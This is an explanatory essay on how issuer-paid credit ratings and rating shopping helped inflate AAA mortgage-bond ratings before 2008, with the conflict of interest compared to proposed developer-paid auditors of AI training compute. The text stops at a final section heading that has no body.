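# Issuer-paid credit ratings before 2008 and the case against compute auditors paid by AI developers

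## Credit ratings, training compute and who pays for the check

A credit rating agency grades bonds, which are loans split into pieces that investors can buy. The grade gives the agency's view of whether the issuer, the borrower that sells the bond, will repay. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Since the early 1970s the issuer has usually chosen and paid the agency that grades its bond, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Before the financial crisis of 2008 the agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to a very large volume of bonds backed by American home loans, and then had to downgrade many of them. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that 63 percent of the 2005–2007 mortgage bonds first rated AAA had lost that grade by June 2009, and 52 percent had fallen below the level that bank regulators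 treat as safe.

Many commentators blamed inflated credit ratings before 2008 on the fees issuers paid, since an agency that depends on sellers for its income has a reason to flatter what they sell. The same complaint seems to apply to a proposal in AI policy that outside auditors certify how much computation a developer used to train a model. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor (developer-pays), the auditor also has a reason to please its client. Both are certifiers, outside bodies whose statements other people rely on. How similar they are depends on the details of each case, and credit ratings have more than a century of history to examine.

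### What a rating states

S&P's scale runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB and BB to C, with D for an issuer that has already missed payments. S&P describes AAA as an "extremely strong capacity to meet financial commitments". Bonds rated BBB− or better are investment grade and those rated lower are speculative, a distinction that much financial law depends on.

The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010) describes ratings as judgments, or "opinions", which is apt because a rating is a forecast. S&P's ratings concern the probability that the lender will suffer some loss, while Moody's and Fitch also consider how large the loss would be. Cantor and Packer, in *The credit rating industry* (1994), found that ratings ranked borrowers accurately by their risk of default, but that the meaning of a given letter varied over time and between agencies.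 An agency could therefore rank every bond correctly and still give too many of them AAA ratings in a given year.

The bonds at the centre of the 2008 crisis were residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS). An RMBS pays its bondholders from the mortgage payments on a pool of home loans, often hundreds or thousands of them. Ginnie Mae, a US government housing agency, sold the first in 1970 and guaranteed investors against default. Commercial and investment banks later packaged loans themselves without such a guarantee, and from the late 1990s they increasingly relied on tranches instead.

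A tranche is a slice of a pooled security with a fixed place in the order in which investors take losses. If a $100 million pool has a $20 million junior tranche, the junior holders absorb the first $20 million of losses, and the senior holders lose money only if losses exceed that amount. Actual deals often had a dozen or more tranches. The junior tranches allowed banks to create AAA bonds from loans that were individually far below AAA, provided that someone had correctly judged how large those tranches needed to be.

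In the mortgage market, a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) was a bond whose payments came from a pool of other bonds, often the riskier slices of RMBS, and banks divided it into tranches in turn. Lynch (2009), in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, reports that as many as 200 mortgage securities could back a single CDO. Few investors could examine the households whose mortgages ultimately backed a CDO, so they relied on the rating.

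### Who paid for ratings, and why that changed

Investors paid for the first credit ratings. In 1909 John Moody published a manual rating dozens of American railroad bonds and sold it to bond investors. Poor's, a forerunner of S&P, began selling ratings to investors in 1916, and Fitch did the same in 1924. The agencies were tiny. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), an archival history of how ratings entered federal securities law, repeats an estimate that Moody's never had more than four staff between 1920 and 1935. Investors were free to ignore the manuals, but enough of them found the contents worth the price to keep the agencies in business.

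That freedom narrowed in 1936, when federal bank regulators limited commercial banks to buying bonds rated investment grade in "recognized rating manuals". The regulators wanted banks to hold safe assets, and using the manuals meant they didn't have to decide which bonds were safe. They dropped the reference to manuals in 1938 after objections but kept the distinction between investment grade and speculative, so in practice the agencies still decided which bonds banks could buy. State insurance regulators wrote ratings into their own rules over the following decades. As White observes, even investors who did their own analysis now wanted to know the ratings, because the ratings determined what banks could buy.

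Rating agencies began charging issuers in stages. S&P decided in 1968 to charge the local governments whose bonds it rated. For corporate bonds, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) dates Moody's switch to 1970 and S&P's to July 1974. Already in 1968, a New York Times reporter asked Brenton Harries, an S&P vice-president, whether the fees might create a conflict of interest, and he said they would not.

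Nobody has thoroughly explored why the agencies switched, in White's view, and the usual explanations are partly conjecture.

The best-known explanation is the spread of fast, cheap photocopying in the late 1960s, which let investors share a manual with others who had not bought it. An article in the magazine *Regulation* (2002) treats this as the likely main cause, and White adds that press reports from the period described agencies struggling to raise enough money from investors. Copying worsened a problem that every seller of information faces. As Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017) explain in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they have no reason to pay. It is also hard to keep the information from people who never paid. Charging the issuer removes the problem, because the agency can then publish the rating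 free to everyone. Sangiorgi and Spatt count this as an advantage of issuer-pays, since bond prices then reflect information that a subscription business would want to restrict to its subscribers.

A different explanation starts with the 1970 bankruptcy of the railway company Penn Central, which ended a long period with few large corporate defaults. Investors grew warier, and sound companies became more willing to pay for proof that they were sound. The timing fits the corporate bond market, but this explanation cannot account for S&P's decision to charge local governments, which came two years earlier.

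Regulation may also explain why the agencies began charging issuers. Banks and insurers needed ratings before they could buy bonds, so issuers needed ratings to reach them, and the agencies may have noticed that issuers had little choice but to pay. But the bank rule dated from 1936, so it explains why issuers would pay when asked, but not why the agencies waited three decades to ask. It seems most plausible that regulation created the demand among issuers, and that copying (along with Penn Central on the corporate side) pushed the agencies to charge them.

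Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which allows an unusually clean test of whether issuer payment changed ratings. Jiang and colleagues compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began to charge, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of one rating category, which lowered the bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

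A later study of the same episode suggests an explanation other than flattery. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies on issuer fees became more accurate and more timely in predicting default, relative to agencies on investor fees. On this reading, the ratings rose because they carried better information. The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found also fits both interpretations, since a higher fee can buy more analysis as well as more goodwill. The agencies did hire, and by 1995 S&P employed 800 analysts and Moody's 560. White also reports no noticeable lapses in corporate, municipal or sovereign ratings in the three decades after the switch, a period in which the agencies had a reputation for toughness. A rise of a fifth of a category is in any case small beside the collapse of AAA mortgage bonds. Issuer fees alone do not explain 2008,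 since they had been around for more than thirty years.

### The 1975 designation

While the rating agencies were changing who paid them, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was revising its net capital rule, which governs how much capital broker-dealers must hold. Broker-dealers are firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves. The rule counts their securities at less than full value, a reduction known as a haircut, and the SEC wanted smaller haircuts for safer bonds. To settle whose ratings would count, it created the status of nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO) in 1975 and gave it to Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

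SEC staff had good reason to hesitate to use ratings. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* draws on the agency's archives to show that some officials preferred to rely on market prices. They had read the SEC's 1972 report on Penn Central. It found that the Moody's division that rated short-term company debt had kept the railway at "prime" until three weeks before it went bankrupt, although people there had known by 1969 that bankruptcy was possible. The New York Stock Exchange already used ratings in its own capital rule, and firms close to it successfully pressed the SEC to do the same. The final rule required ratings from at least two NRSROs but did not name the agencies or explain how another firm could qualify. The SEC named them in a letter to the investment bank Lehman Brothers in March 1976. It published criteria only after Congress ordered it to in 2006.

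Bank, insurance and pension regulators soon began referring to NRSROs in their own rules, and the rules for money-market funds did the same in the early 1990s. The SEC recognized only four more agencies in the 25 years after 1975, and mergers had reduced the list to the original three by the end of 2000. During the mortgage boom, a bank that wanted to hold a privately issued RMBS therefore needed a rating from one of very few firms, whatever it thought of their work. The issuer's fee paid for an opinion on the bond and for access to portfolios that could not legally have held it without a rating.

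The legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls this privilege a "regulatory license" and argues that it let ratings stay profitable even as they lost their value as information. *Ratings Reform* (Coffee 2011) shows that the choice of remedy depends on the diagnosis. Critics who see the agencies mainly as gatekeepers with a conflict of interest want to make them liable for bad ratings or stop issuers from choosing them, while critics who blame the license want to remove ratings from regulation. The second remedy is hard to apply to AI, because a certified compute figure would exist to serve a regulation.

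### Training compute and the auditor who would check it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models can't test a model before it exists, but they can use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and developers know roughly how much they will use because they must reserve the chips in advance. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, therefore discuss having developers notify the regulator when they commit the resources for a training run, before training begins.

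A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has high-impact capabilities, and the model's developer has extra duties, such as assessing it for serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

A compute auditor would be an outside body that checks and certifies the developer's figure. It might estimate the total from the hardware (how many chips ran, for how long and how heavily they were used), estimate it again from the size of the model and its training data, and check whether the two estimates agree. Erben and colleagues list this kind of comparison among the possible ways to verify a declared run. Undeclared runs are a separate problem. For verification more generally, Erben and colleagues also consider protecting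 whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

This role is largely a proposal. The AI audits that law now requires cover safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks. They do not cover the operation count. Under the AI Act, the developer itself notifies the European Commission that a model has crossed the threshold, and the Act does not require an outside certificate for that notice. It is uncertain whether any law elsewhere will require one by December 2026. For now, the argument about having developers pay their auditors has to rest mostly on how the arrangement would probably work and on what happened in other fields.

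Credit ratings are an imperfect guide to compute audits. Issuers want high ratings, whereas a developer whose training run used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would prefer a certificate for 0.9 × 10^25. Sangiorgi and Spatt note that rating agencies assess future risk, while financial auditors confirm what has already happened and so have little scope for disagreement. A finished training run is also in the past, which should make disagreement less likely. But Erben and colleagues report that compute is difficult to count for complex model designs and that the field needs standardised methods, so an auditor would still have to choose how to count it.

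Changing who pays does not guarantee a neutral rating either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) offers preliminary evidence that agencies paid by investors tend to issue ratings that suit their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. Everyone who pays for a certificate has some interest in the result. Studies need to test whether payment by the inspected party biases the result, and how the effect varies with what that party gains from a wrong answer, whether it can switch certifiers, how much the method leaves to judgement, how likely anyone is to find an error, and who bears the loss when they do.

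## How a pool of mortgages became top-rated bonds

Subprime mortgages are loans to people with low credit scores or short credit histories. Lenders made about $600 billion of them in 2006, or 22 percent of all American mortgages that year, according to *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009). These loans fell below the standards of the government-sponsored housing agencies, so Wall Street banks packaged many of them instead. The bank running a deal, called the arranger, gathered the loans in a separate legal entity and asked one or more rating agencies to rate each tranche.

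### From loan data to rating

The arranger sent the agency a data file with a line for each loan. Each line typically gave the borrower's credit score, the loan's size relative to the house's value, the type of interest rate, the location, and whether the borrower had documented an income. The agencies generally did not compare these entries with the original loan papers, and considered checking them the job of the lender and the arranger.

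An analyst then ran the file through the agency's model, which estimated how many loans would default and how much money each default would cost. Suppose the model predicted that borrowers who owed 12 percent of the pool's value would default, and that selling their houses would recover 60 percent of what they owed. The pool would then lose 4.8 percent. An AAA tranche had to withstand much worse losses than expected, so the agency also estimated losses under severe conditions. If the loss in the scenario used for AAA was 20 percent, a $100 million pool needed $20 million of junior tranches to absorb it, and the remaining $80 million could be rated AAA.

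The size of that cushion largely determined the arranger's profit, because investors accepted the lowest interest on AAA bonds. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) recounts that S&P revised its subprime model in July 2006 and concluded that investment-grade tranches needed 40 percent more protection. For the $100 million pool, that would raise the cushion to $28 million and leave $72 million of AAA bonds. Unlike a company with a poor rating, which cannot easily redesign itself, the arranger could also rework a deal until it reached the rating it wanted. SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies* quotes the SEC's examination of the agencies on this reworking of deals.

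Until December 2006, Moody's analysts rated each new subprime pool by comparing it with subprime pools that Moody's had already rated, rather than running it through the company's RMBS model. Any mistake in the earlier ratings could therefore pass into the new one.

Besides the model's loss estimate, analysts examined the deal's legal structure, the order in which cash would reach each tranche, and any other protection for senior holders. A rating committee then voted. Committees did not always follow a settled procedure. In May 2005 an S&P analyst complained that three written no votes, including the analyst's own, had lost to four yes votes from unidentified people whose reasoning was not recorded. An analyst at Moody's wrote that committee chairs had given different guidance on how much extra protection a bond needed to reach the top grade.

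After investors bought the bonds, the agency's contract required it to keep the rating current, a task known as surveillance. Issuers paid an annual fee for it. Moody's and S&P each had a separate division for this work, which covered tens of thousands of securities by the height of the boom.

### Two bonds and a correlation

The cushion protects senior investors only if most of the loans do not fail together. A pool of two bonds shows why. Each bond has a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The arranger issues two tranches of $1 each. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do.

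If the defaults are independent, the chance that both bonds default is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. The chance that neither defaults is 90 percent of 90 percent, or 81 percent, so the junior tranche fails 19 percent of the time. The arranger has made a fairly safe bond out of two risky ones. But if the two bonds always default together, both tranches fail 10 percent of the time, and the senior tranche is no safer than the junior one.

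Real cases lie in between. Writing *p* for each bond's chance of default and *ρ* for the default correlation, which is 0 for independent defaults and 1 for defaults that always coincide, the chance that both default is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 10 percent this gives:

| Default correlation | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
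| 0.4 | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The two failure rates in each row add up to 20 percent because the pool loses 20 cents on average whatever the correlation, and tranching only changes who bears that loss. An analyst could judge the risk of each bond perfectly and still rate the senior tranche too highly by assuming that defaults were more independent than they were.

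The correlation among mortgage defaults depends heavily on house prices. A borrower who falls behind while prices are rising can usually sell the house or refinance the loan. When prices fall across the country, many borrowers lose both options at once. To estimate that effect from data, an agency needed records of how similar loans performed when house prices fell, but large-scale subprime lending was too new to supply them.

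### From junior tranches to AAA CDOs

Each RMBS left the arranger with lower-rated tranches to sell, and CDOs bought them. In the two-bond example, an arranger can combine the junior tranches of two such pools, each of which fails 19 percent of the time, and issue a new senior tranche that fails only if both junior tranches fail. If defaults are independent, the new tranche fails 3.6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the original bonds. Of the $4 in the two original pools, $3 is now in tranches that fail less often than the bonds behind them. If all four bonds always default together, every tranche fails 10 percent of the time, so none is safer than the original bonds.

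This process produced large numbers of AAA bonds. According to Griffin and Tang's study of CDO ratings, most CDO notes issued before mid-2007 were rated AAA. CDOs backed by other pooled securities grew from 2.6 percent of CDO issuance by value in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006, according to Moody's figures reported by Coval and colleagues.

The AAA grade left little room for error. In Fitch's historical data, the annual default rate was 0.02 percent for AAA corporate bonds and 0.75 percent for those rated BBB−, the lowest investment grade. All ten investment grades fit within that range, so a small mistake in estimating a corporate bond's risk might move its rating by a grade. To see how such a mistake would affect a CDO, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years and would repay half its value if it did. The default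 correlation was 0.2 within each pool and zero between pools.

The researchers divided each of 40 pools into three tranches. The junior tranche took losses up to 6 percent of the pool, the middle tranche took losses from 6 to 12 percent, and the senior tranche took the rest. The senior tranche earned AAA and the middle one BBB−. The researchers then pooled the 40 middle tranches into a CDO and divided it at the same points. Everything above the first 6 percent of the CDO earned AAA, so 94 percent of a pool of BBB− securities was now rated AAA.

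The researchers then changed one assumption at a time and rated the tranches again. The table gives their results without plus and minus signs.

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation 0.4 | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% | Default chance 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond pool, senior | AAA | A | AAA | A | BBB |
| Bond pool, middle | BBB | BB | B | CCC | CC |
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |
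| CDO, middle | AAA | B | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |

If the original bonds' chance of default rises from 5 to 7.5 percent, they stay in the BB range, but the CDO's middle tranche falls from AAA to BBB. At 10 percent, that tranche loses half its expected payoff. The senior tranche of an ordinary bond pool is also downgraded at 10 percent, but its expected payoff falls by only 0.01 percent. Most of the CDO's fragility came from the second round of pooling, because the collateral consisted of thin tranches that a modest rise in losses could wipe out.

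Real mortgage CDOs were probably more fragile than the simulated one, in which defaults in different pools were independent. Real mortgage pools often contained loans from the same regions and years, and the securities backed by them later lost value together. An index of 20 BBB mortgage securities, all backed by subprime loans, traded above 98 cents on the dollar at its peak and at about 5 cents by August 2008. A CDO built from securities like these had almost no value left to divide among its investors.

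Even if their AAA ratings had been accurate, these bonds would have been more likely than a safe company's debt to fail in a broad downturn. Pooling averages out the misfortunes of individual borrowers but leaves the risk of a downturn that hits many of them at once, so senior tranches fail mainly when the whole economy is doing badly. Investors should demand more interest for that risk. But a rating does not indicate when a bond is likely to fail, so buyers who compared bonds by letter grade had no warning of it.

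### Where judgement entered

Some errors involved no judgement. In May 2008 Moody's admitted that a programming bug had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of pooled securities. Other failures came from decisions that an analyst or manager could reasonably have made differently: which house-price scenarios to use, what correlation to assume, whether to accept unverified loan data, how long to keep an old model, and when to depart from a model's result. Any of these decisions could have been lenient, and whether one was depends largely on what staff knew at the time and whether a stricter choice would have lost the agency business.

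Fitch described its house-price assumption on a call with investors in March 2007. Coval and colleagues quote an account of the call by Robert Rodriguez, head of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, whose colleague asked the questions. Fitch's staff said their model relied on prices rising by a low or middling single-digit percentage, as they had for 50 years. The model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and would break down completely if they fell by 1 or 2 percent for an extended period. Losses might then reach the AA or AAA tranches. This is one critic's recollection, but Fitch's readiness to explain the assumption to investors suggests that its staff believed it. Moody's and S&P also had limited evidence, because most of the available subprime data came from the boom that began in the mid-1990s.

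Others shared the mistake. Regulators tied banks' capital requirements to ratings, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, concluded in 2011 that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies (Bradshaw 2020, *Credit Rating Agencies*). The investment banks kept large amounts of these assets themselves, which is evidence against a general belief that the ratings were false (although low capital requirements also made AAA bonds attractive to hold). The agencies could have been more cautious by treating default rates and correlations as uncertain and rating each tranche across a range of plausible values. Coval and colleagues recommend this approach and observe that it would have produced far fewer AAA bonds.

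S&P's correlation figure for mortgage securities proved much too low. Its CDO model ran 100,000 simulated outcomes for each pool and relied on assumptions where historical data were missing. Richard Gugliada, the former head of S&P's CDO group, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that S&P had set the correlation at 30 out of 100 for corporate bonds and 40 for RMBS. He thought the crisis showed that the RMBS figure should have been 80 or 90. In the two-bond example, a similar change in correlation, from 0.4 to 0.85, would raise the senior tranche's failure rate from 4.6 to nearly 9 percent, though S&P's parameter may not be the same quantity as the correlation in that example.

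The evidence on correlation suggests neglect more than a decision to please clients. In March 2006 an outside fund manager wrote to S&P about an apparent mistake in its newer CDO model, which treated two companies in the same region as slightly correlated if they were in different industries and as uncorrelated if they were in the same one. S&P's staff already knew and had postponed the correction until the next update. Moody's handled correlation with a diversity score, which suited CDOs that mixed assets such as credit-card debt and aircraft leases, but by 2004 most CDOs held mainly RMBS. Gary Witt, a Moody's managing director, worked on a better method at night and on weekends because deals filled the working week, and Moody's adopted part of it in June 2005. He told the Subcommittee that he had thought Moody's was spending too little to get the ratings right, though he had not believed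 they were wrong.

Even a good model could underestimate losses if it used unverified loan data, because a borrower might have invented an income or an appraiser might have inflated a house's value. An agency could say that it rated the deal as the arranger described it, but that defence weakened as evidence of fraud accumulated. The FBI warned publicly about mortgage fraud from 2004, and a director in S&P's group for evaluating loan servicers wrote in August 2006 that appraisal and underwriting fraud had been "rampant" for some time.

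The agencies' use of old models is harder to judge. S&P bought data on about 640,000 loans in 2002, but the equation it derived from them predicted fewer defaults on adjustable-rate loans than on fixed-rate ones. S&P found this implausible and, defensibly, left the equation out of its model. It bought data on another 2.9 million loans in 2005 and told the Subcommittee that it had made serious efforts to analyse them. But Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's RMBS ratings until 2005, testified that analysts had developed better ways to predict default and that management would not pay to put them into use because S&P already dominated the market. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its RMBS model between 2002 and 2006, although it improved the model in other ways.

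Both agencies adopted stricter RMBS models in 2006 but did not use them to retest bonds they had already rated. A pool rated in June could keep a top rating that an identical pool would not have received in August. The agencies argued that the payment record of existing loans was a better guide than a model. This argument has some merit for older loans, but many of the loans were less than a year old, and a good record while house prices were rising was weak evidence of what would follow. An S&P manager's email from October 2005 gave different reasons for usually leaving existing ratings alone: too few staff, a lack of suitable models in the surveillance group, and the market disruption that mass rating changes could cause. Several S&P managers and analysts confirmed to the Subcommittee that the real reasons were a shortage of resources and fear of disruption.

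Limits on surveillance staff also delayed downgrades. A senior S&P executive wrote in July 2007 that staff could downgrade a bond only after it had suffered actual losses, and preferably by no more than three grades at a time. Arrangers saw how the change of model would affect their deals. One CDO trader repeated a theory that banks had "crammed" poor loans into deals in late June 2006 to get them rated before S&P's revision took effect. In May 2007 Morgan Stanley thanked Moody's for being willing to rate a list of unfinished deals under the old method.

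Adjustments outside the model left the most room for leniency, because an outsider could not reconstruct them. The SEC's *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008) covered Moody's, S&P and Fitch. In a passage Bradshaw cites, the staff found that agencies had made "out of model adjustments" without recording the reason. The trade-press article *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* adds that agencies often made such adjustments and in many cases had not fully disclosed their rating criteria.

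An adjustment can be sound, because no model covers every feature of a new kind of deal and an experienced analyst may see a risk or a protection that the model omits. But time for such thought was becoming scarce. Moody's CDO group rated 40 to 60 deals in 1999 with seven lawyers and more than 600 in 2006 with about twelve, so the load per lawyer rose from fewer than nine deals a year to about 50. In an April 2006 email listed among the U.S. Senate's hearing exhibits, a Moody's employee was comfortable keeping levels a committee had already set when the alternative was a large adjustment.

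Because records are missing, it is hard to tell in any single case whether staff made a decision because they believed it was right or because it was convenient, though some described the difference themselves. Moody's chief risk officer wrote in October 2007 that published methods limited a committee's discretion but usually left "plenty of latitude within those boundaries to register market influence". In May 2007, a senior director at S&P discussing a stress test for certain CDOs urged colleagues to be consistent and do something, "unless we have too many deals" in the United States that it could hurt.

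## How issuer fees put pressure on the rating agencies

An arranger with a new mortgage pool could ask several agencies for preliminary ratings and hire the one that offered the most favourable rating, a practice known as rating shopping. WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire* calls the practice particularly prevalent for pooled securities, whose issuers invited agencies to preview the collateral. An agency that feared losing the deal could relax its own standard, which is known as rating catering.

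### One deal, from preview to fee

Suppose an arranger has a $500 million pool. Agency A requires an 18 percent cushion beneath the AAA tranche, Agency B requires 20 percent and Agency C requires 22 percent. If one rating is enough, the arranger hires A and sells $410 million of AAA bonds instead of the $390 million C would allow. If the junior tranches pay 2 percentage points more interest than the AAA bonds, choosing A over C saves $400,000 a year in interest.

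Frank Raiter, S&P's former RMBS head, testified that buyers of mortgage securities generally required ratings from two agencies (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, 2009). In that case, the arranger would drop agency C and build the deal to satisfy agency B, which would still save $200,000 a year. Investors would not normally learn that C had asked for more.

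By that stage C has done much of the analysis and earns little or nothing for it. Lashinsky (2007) reported in *Credit agencies still have questions to answer* that the agencies earned their fee only if the debt sold, although an agency sometimes received a smaller sum for work on a rating it never issued. Sean Egan, whose firm Egan-Jones sells ratings to investors and competes with the large agencies, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that everyone from the mortgage broker to the rating agency earned money only if a deal happened.

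Losing a deal could lead an agency to reconsider its standard. In May 2004 S&P lost a large RMBS deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho. According to emails that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained, S&P had wanted at least 10 percent more protection for investors than Moody's had. An S&P employee wrote that the agency could not win this deal back but had to "address this now" for the sake of future ones. S&P may have been too strict, but the employee was worried about the lost business and mentioned no evidence about the loans.

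### Why a few banks had more leverage than a company

A company that sells bonds every few years has little leverage over a rating agency. If a thousand companies each supply 0.1 percent of an agency's income, losing one hardly matters. An agency can also rate a large company from its published accounts without being hired. A journalist wrote in 1995 that corporate treasurers probably disliked dealing with the agencies.

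Mortgage securities came from a few investment banks that kept returning with new deals. If an agency earns its income equally from ten banks, one unhappy banker can threaten a tenth of it. S&P staff thought about their clients in these terms. In an August 2006 exchange listed among the hearing exhibits of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, one employee asked how many millions Morgan Stanley paid S&P "in the greater scheme of things".

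The banks also controlled the information. Jerome Fons, a managing director for credit policy at Moody's until August 2007, noted in *Testimony of Jerome S. Fons* (2008) that investors generally could not get data on individual loans. Without those data, an agency that lost a deal could not easily publish a rival rating. Fons thought this opacity and the high fees at stake made it relatively easy for the major banks to play the agencies off against one another.

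Bankers who came back month after month could also cite earlier concessions. In August 2006 a Morgan Stanley banker asked S&P to let arrangers choose briefly between its old and new models, as it had at a previous changeover. The S&P manager resisted, but reminded the banker of his frequent help on "tight deals". At Moody's, an analyst complained in May 2006 that Credit Suisse was exploiting light reviews and treating one-off fixes as precedents.

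The agencies also had some bargaining power. Because most deals needed two ratings, a bank that dropped S&P had to satisfy both Moody's and Fitch. In June 2007 Moody's demanded an unusually high fee to rate Belden Point, a Merrill Lynch CDO. Merrill agreed, but said it expected Moody's to work towards "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's answered that the analysis should be independent of the fee. In April 2007 S&P staff discussed a deal whose "ridiculously low fee" could have undermined S&P's prices on later business, and concluded that the cost of taking it was too high. The agencies could hold firm on price, so it is hard to accept that they had no choice but to give way on their rating criteria.

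### Market share inside Moody's and S&P

Managers at both agencies followed market share closely. In late 2003 Brian Clarkson, who later became president of Moody's, praised a team whose derivatives group had rated 96 percent of its market, above its 95 percent target. He also noted that the team's share of commercial-mortgage bonds had fallen from 84 to 75 percent, mainly because competitors had eased their standards. In October 2007, while Moody's was downgrading CDOs daily, its CDO managers were asked by email whether a fall in its share of deals from over 98 percent to 94 percent was a reason for concern.

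Managers who turned business away therefore took a personal risk. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran Moody's ratings of CDOs backed by mortgage securities, told the Subcommittee it was understood that managers could lose their jobs if they lost market share. In a later statement, Kolchinsky (2010) recalled that he could refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

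S&P employees raised commercial concerns when discussing the rating criteria. Managers arranged a meeting in August 2004 to discuss changing the criteria for some CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". In March 2005 Frank Parisi, a director in RMBS research, wrote that S&P could have released a new model months earlier if it had not needed to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". (Alt-A loans went mostly to borrowers with better credit records than subprime borrowers, often with little proof of income.) Three months later he warned colleagues that bending criteria to win deals put the whole S&P franchise at risk.

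Cost also held back better models, without any banker having to threaten anyone. Raiter, who complained about this, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that S&P had built two further versions of its mortgage model, using data on 2.5 million and 10 million loans, and never released them.

Bankers did threaten the agencies over other models. In May 2006 a UBS banker told S&P that its planned RMBS method was "gonna kill" its residential business and might force UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch for CDOs. S&P still introduced its stricter subprime model that July. Citigroup was gentler about a new CDO model in February 2006, saying it would comply if its deal passed and ask for an exception if the deal failed. When a Nomura banker raised the possibility of dropping S&P from a deal in May 2005, S&P analysts hesitated and then recommended approval along the lines he had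 proposed.

### Exceptions and unwelcome analysts

The agencies made many of their concessions on individual deals close to completion. In February 2007 a Chase banker complained that Moody's was about to rate a deal three grades below another agency's rating. A Moody's manager replied that a colleague was looking into changes to the method that should benefit the bank. An S&P director called a Goldman Sachs request on a CDO named Abacus 2006-12 a significant departure from S&P's criteria, then suggested leaving the issue for future deals because time was short. Arrangers had often begun selling a deal before the agency finished its work, so a late objection was expensive for everyone involved.

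The rating of Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 is the best-documented example of this pressure. In March 2007, S&P analysts complained that a UBS banker would not model the deal's payments as S&P's criteria required. A senior director saw no reason to tolerate this and expected such deals to perform badly. The analysts kept working on the deal and reported that the tranche meant to earn a BBB rating was failing S&P's test by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). The next day they found a mistake that had made the model too strict, and the tranche passed.

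S&P rated eight of the nine tranches investment grade in April 2007, three of them AAA. Moody's had issued similar ratings, but by October it had downgraded all but one tranche to junk. The analysts may well have been right to correct the mistake. But if analysts look for errors mainly when a deal fails the model's tests, they will mostly find errors that made the model too strict. Ratings will then drift upwards even when each correction is sound.

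Banks also objected to particular analysts. Richard Michalek, a senior analyst at Moody's, told the Subcommittee that Credit Suisse First Boston and Merrill Lynch had asked for him to be replaced, and that a Goldman Sachs manager had praised his thoroughness before asking for someone else. His former superior confirmed the account. Michalek also recalled Clarkson telling him that bankers found him difficult and asking for reasons not to fire him.

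Yuri Yoshizawa, who headed Moody's derivatives group, agreed that she had taken analysts off some banks' deals. She said she did it to protect them from abusive bankers, though she could not recall ever barring a banker instead. Kolchinsky disputed this and said management had granted bankers' requests to placate them. Either way, the bank got a different analyst, and the remaining analysts could see that close scrutiny might get them taken off deals too.

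The Subcommittee selected these emails from hundreds of thousands of documents, so they show that bankers applied pressure and sometimes got what they wanted, but not how often. Some of the former employees may also have resented their old employers. The strongest evidence of pressure comes from managers who described it while it was happening, before anyone knew that investigators would read their messages.

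Fons blamed much of the failure on the issuer-pays model and rating shopping, though he also agreed with criticism of the rating methods. He dated the change at Moody's to the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the company began charging issuers. After a 1994 magazine article reported issuers' frustration with Moody's, management set out to make the company easier to deal with. When Moody's became an independent public company in 2000, stock options gave managers more to gain from higher revenue, and people with a talent for business were promoted ahead of the best analysts.

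This timing helps explain how Moody's could charge issuers for decades and keep its reputation for toughness. The conflict of interest came from issuer fees, but it seems to have become much more damaging once managers could profit personally from growth and a few banks controlled a large flow of deals. Fons said the analysts he worked with took their responsibilities seriously and had high moral character.

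### How shopping biases honest ratings

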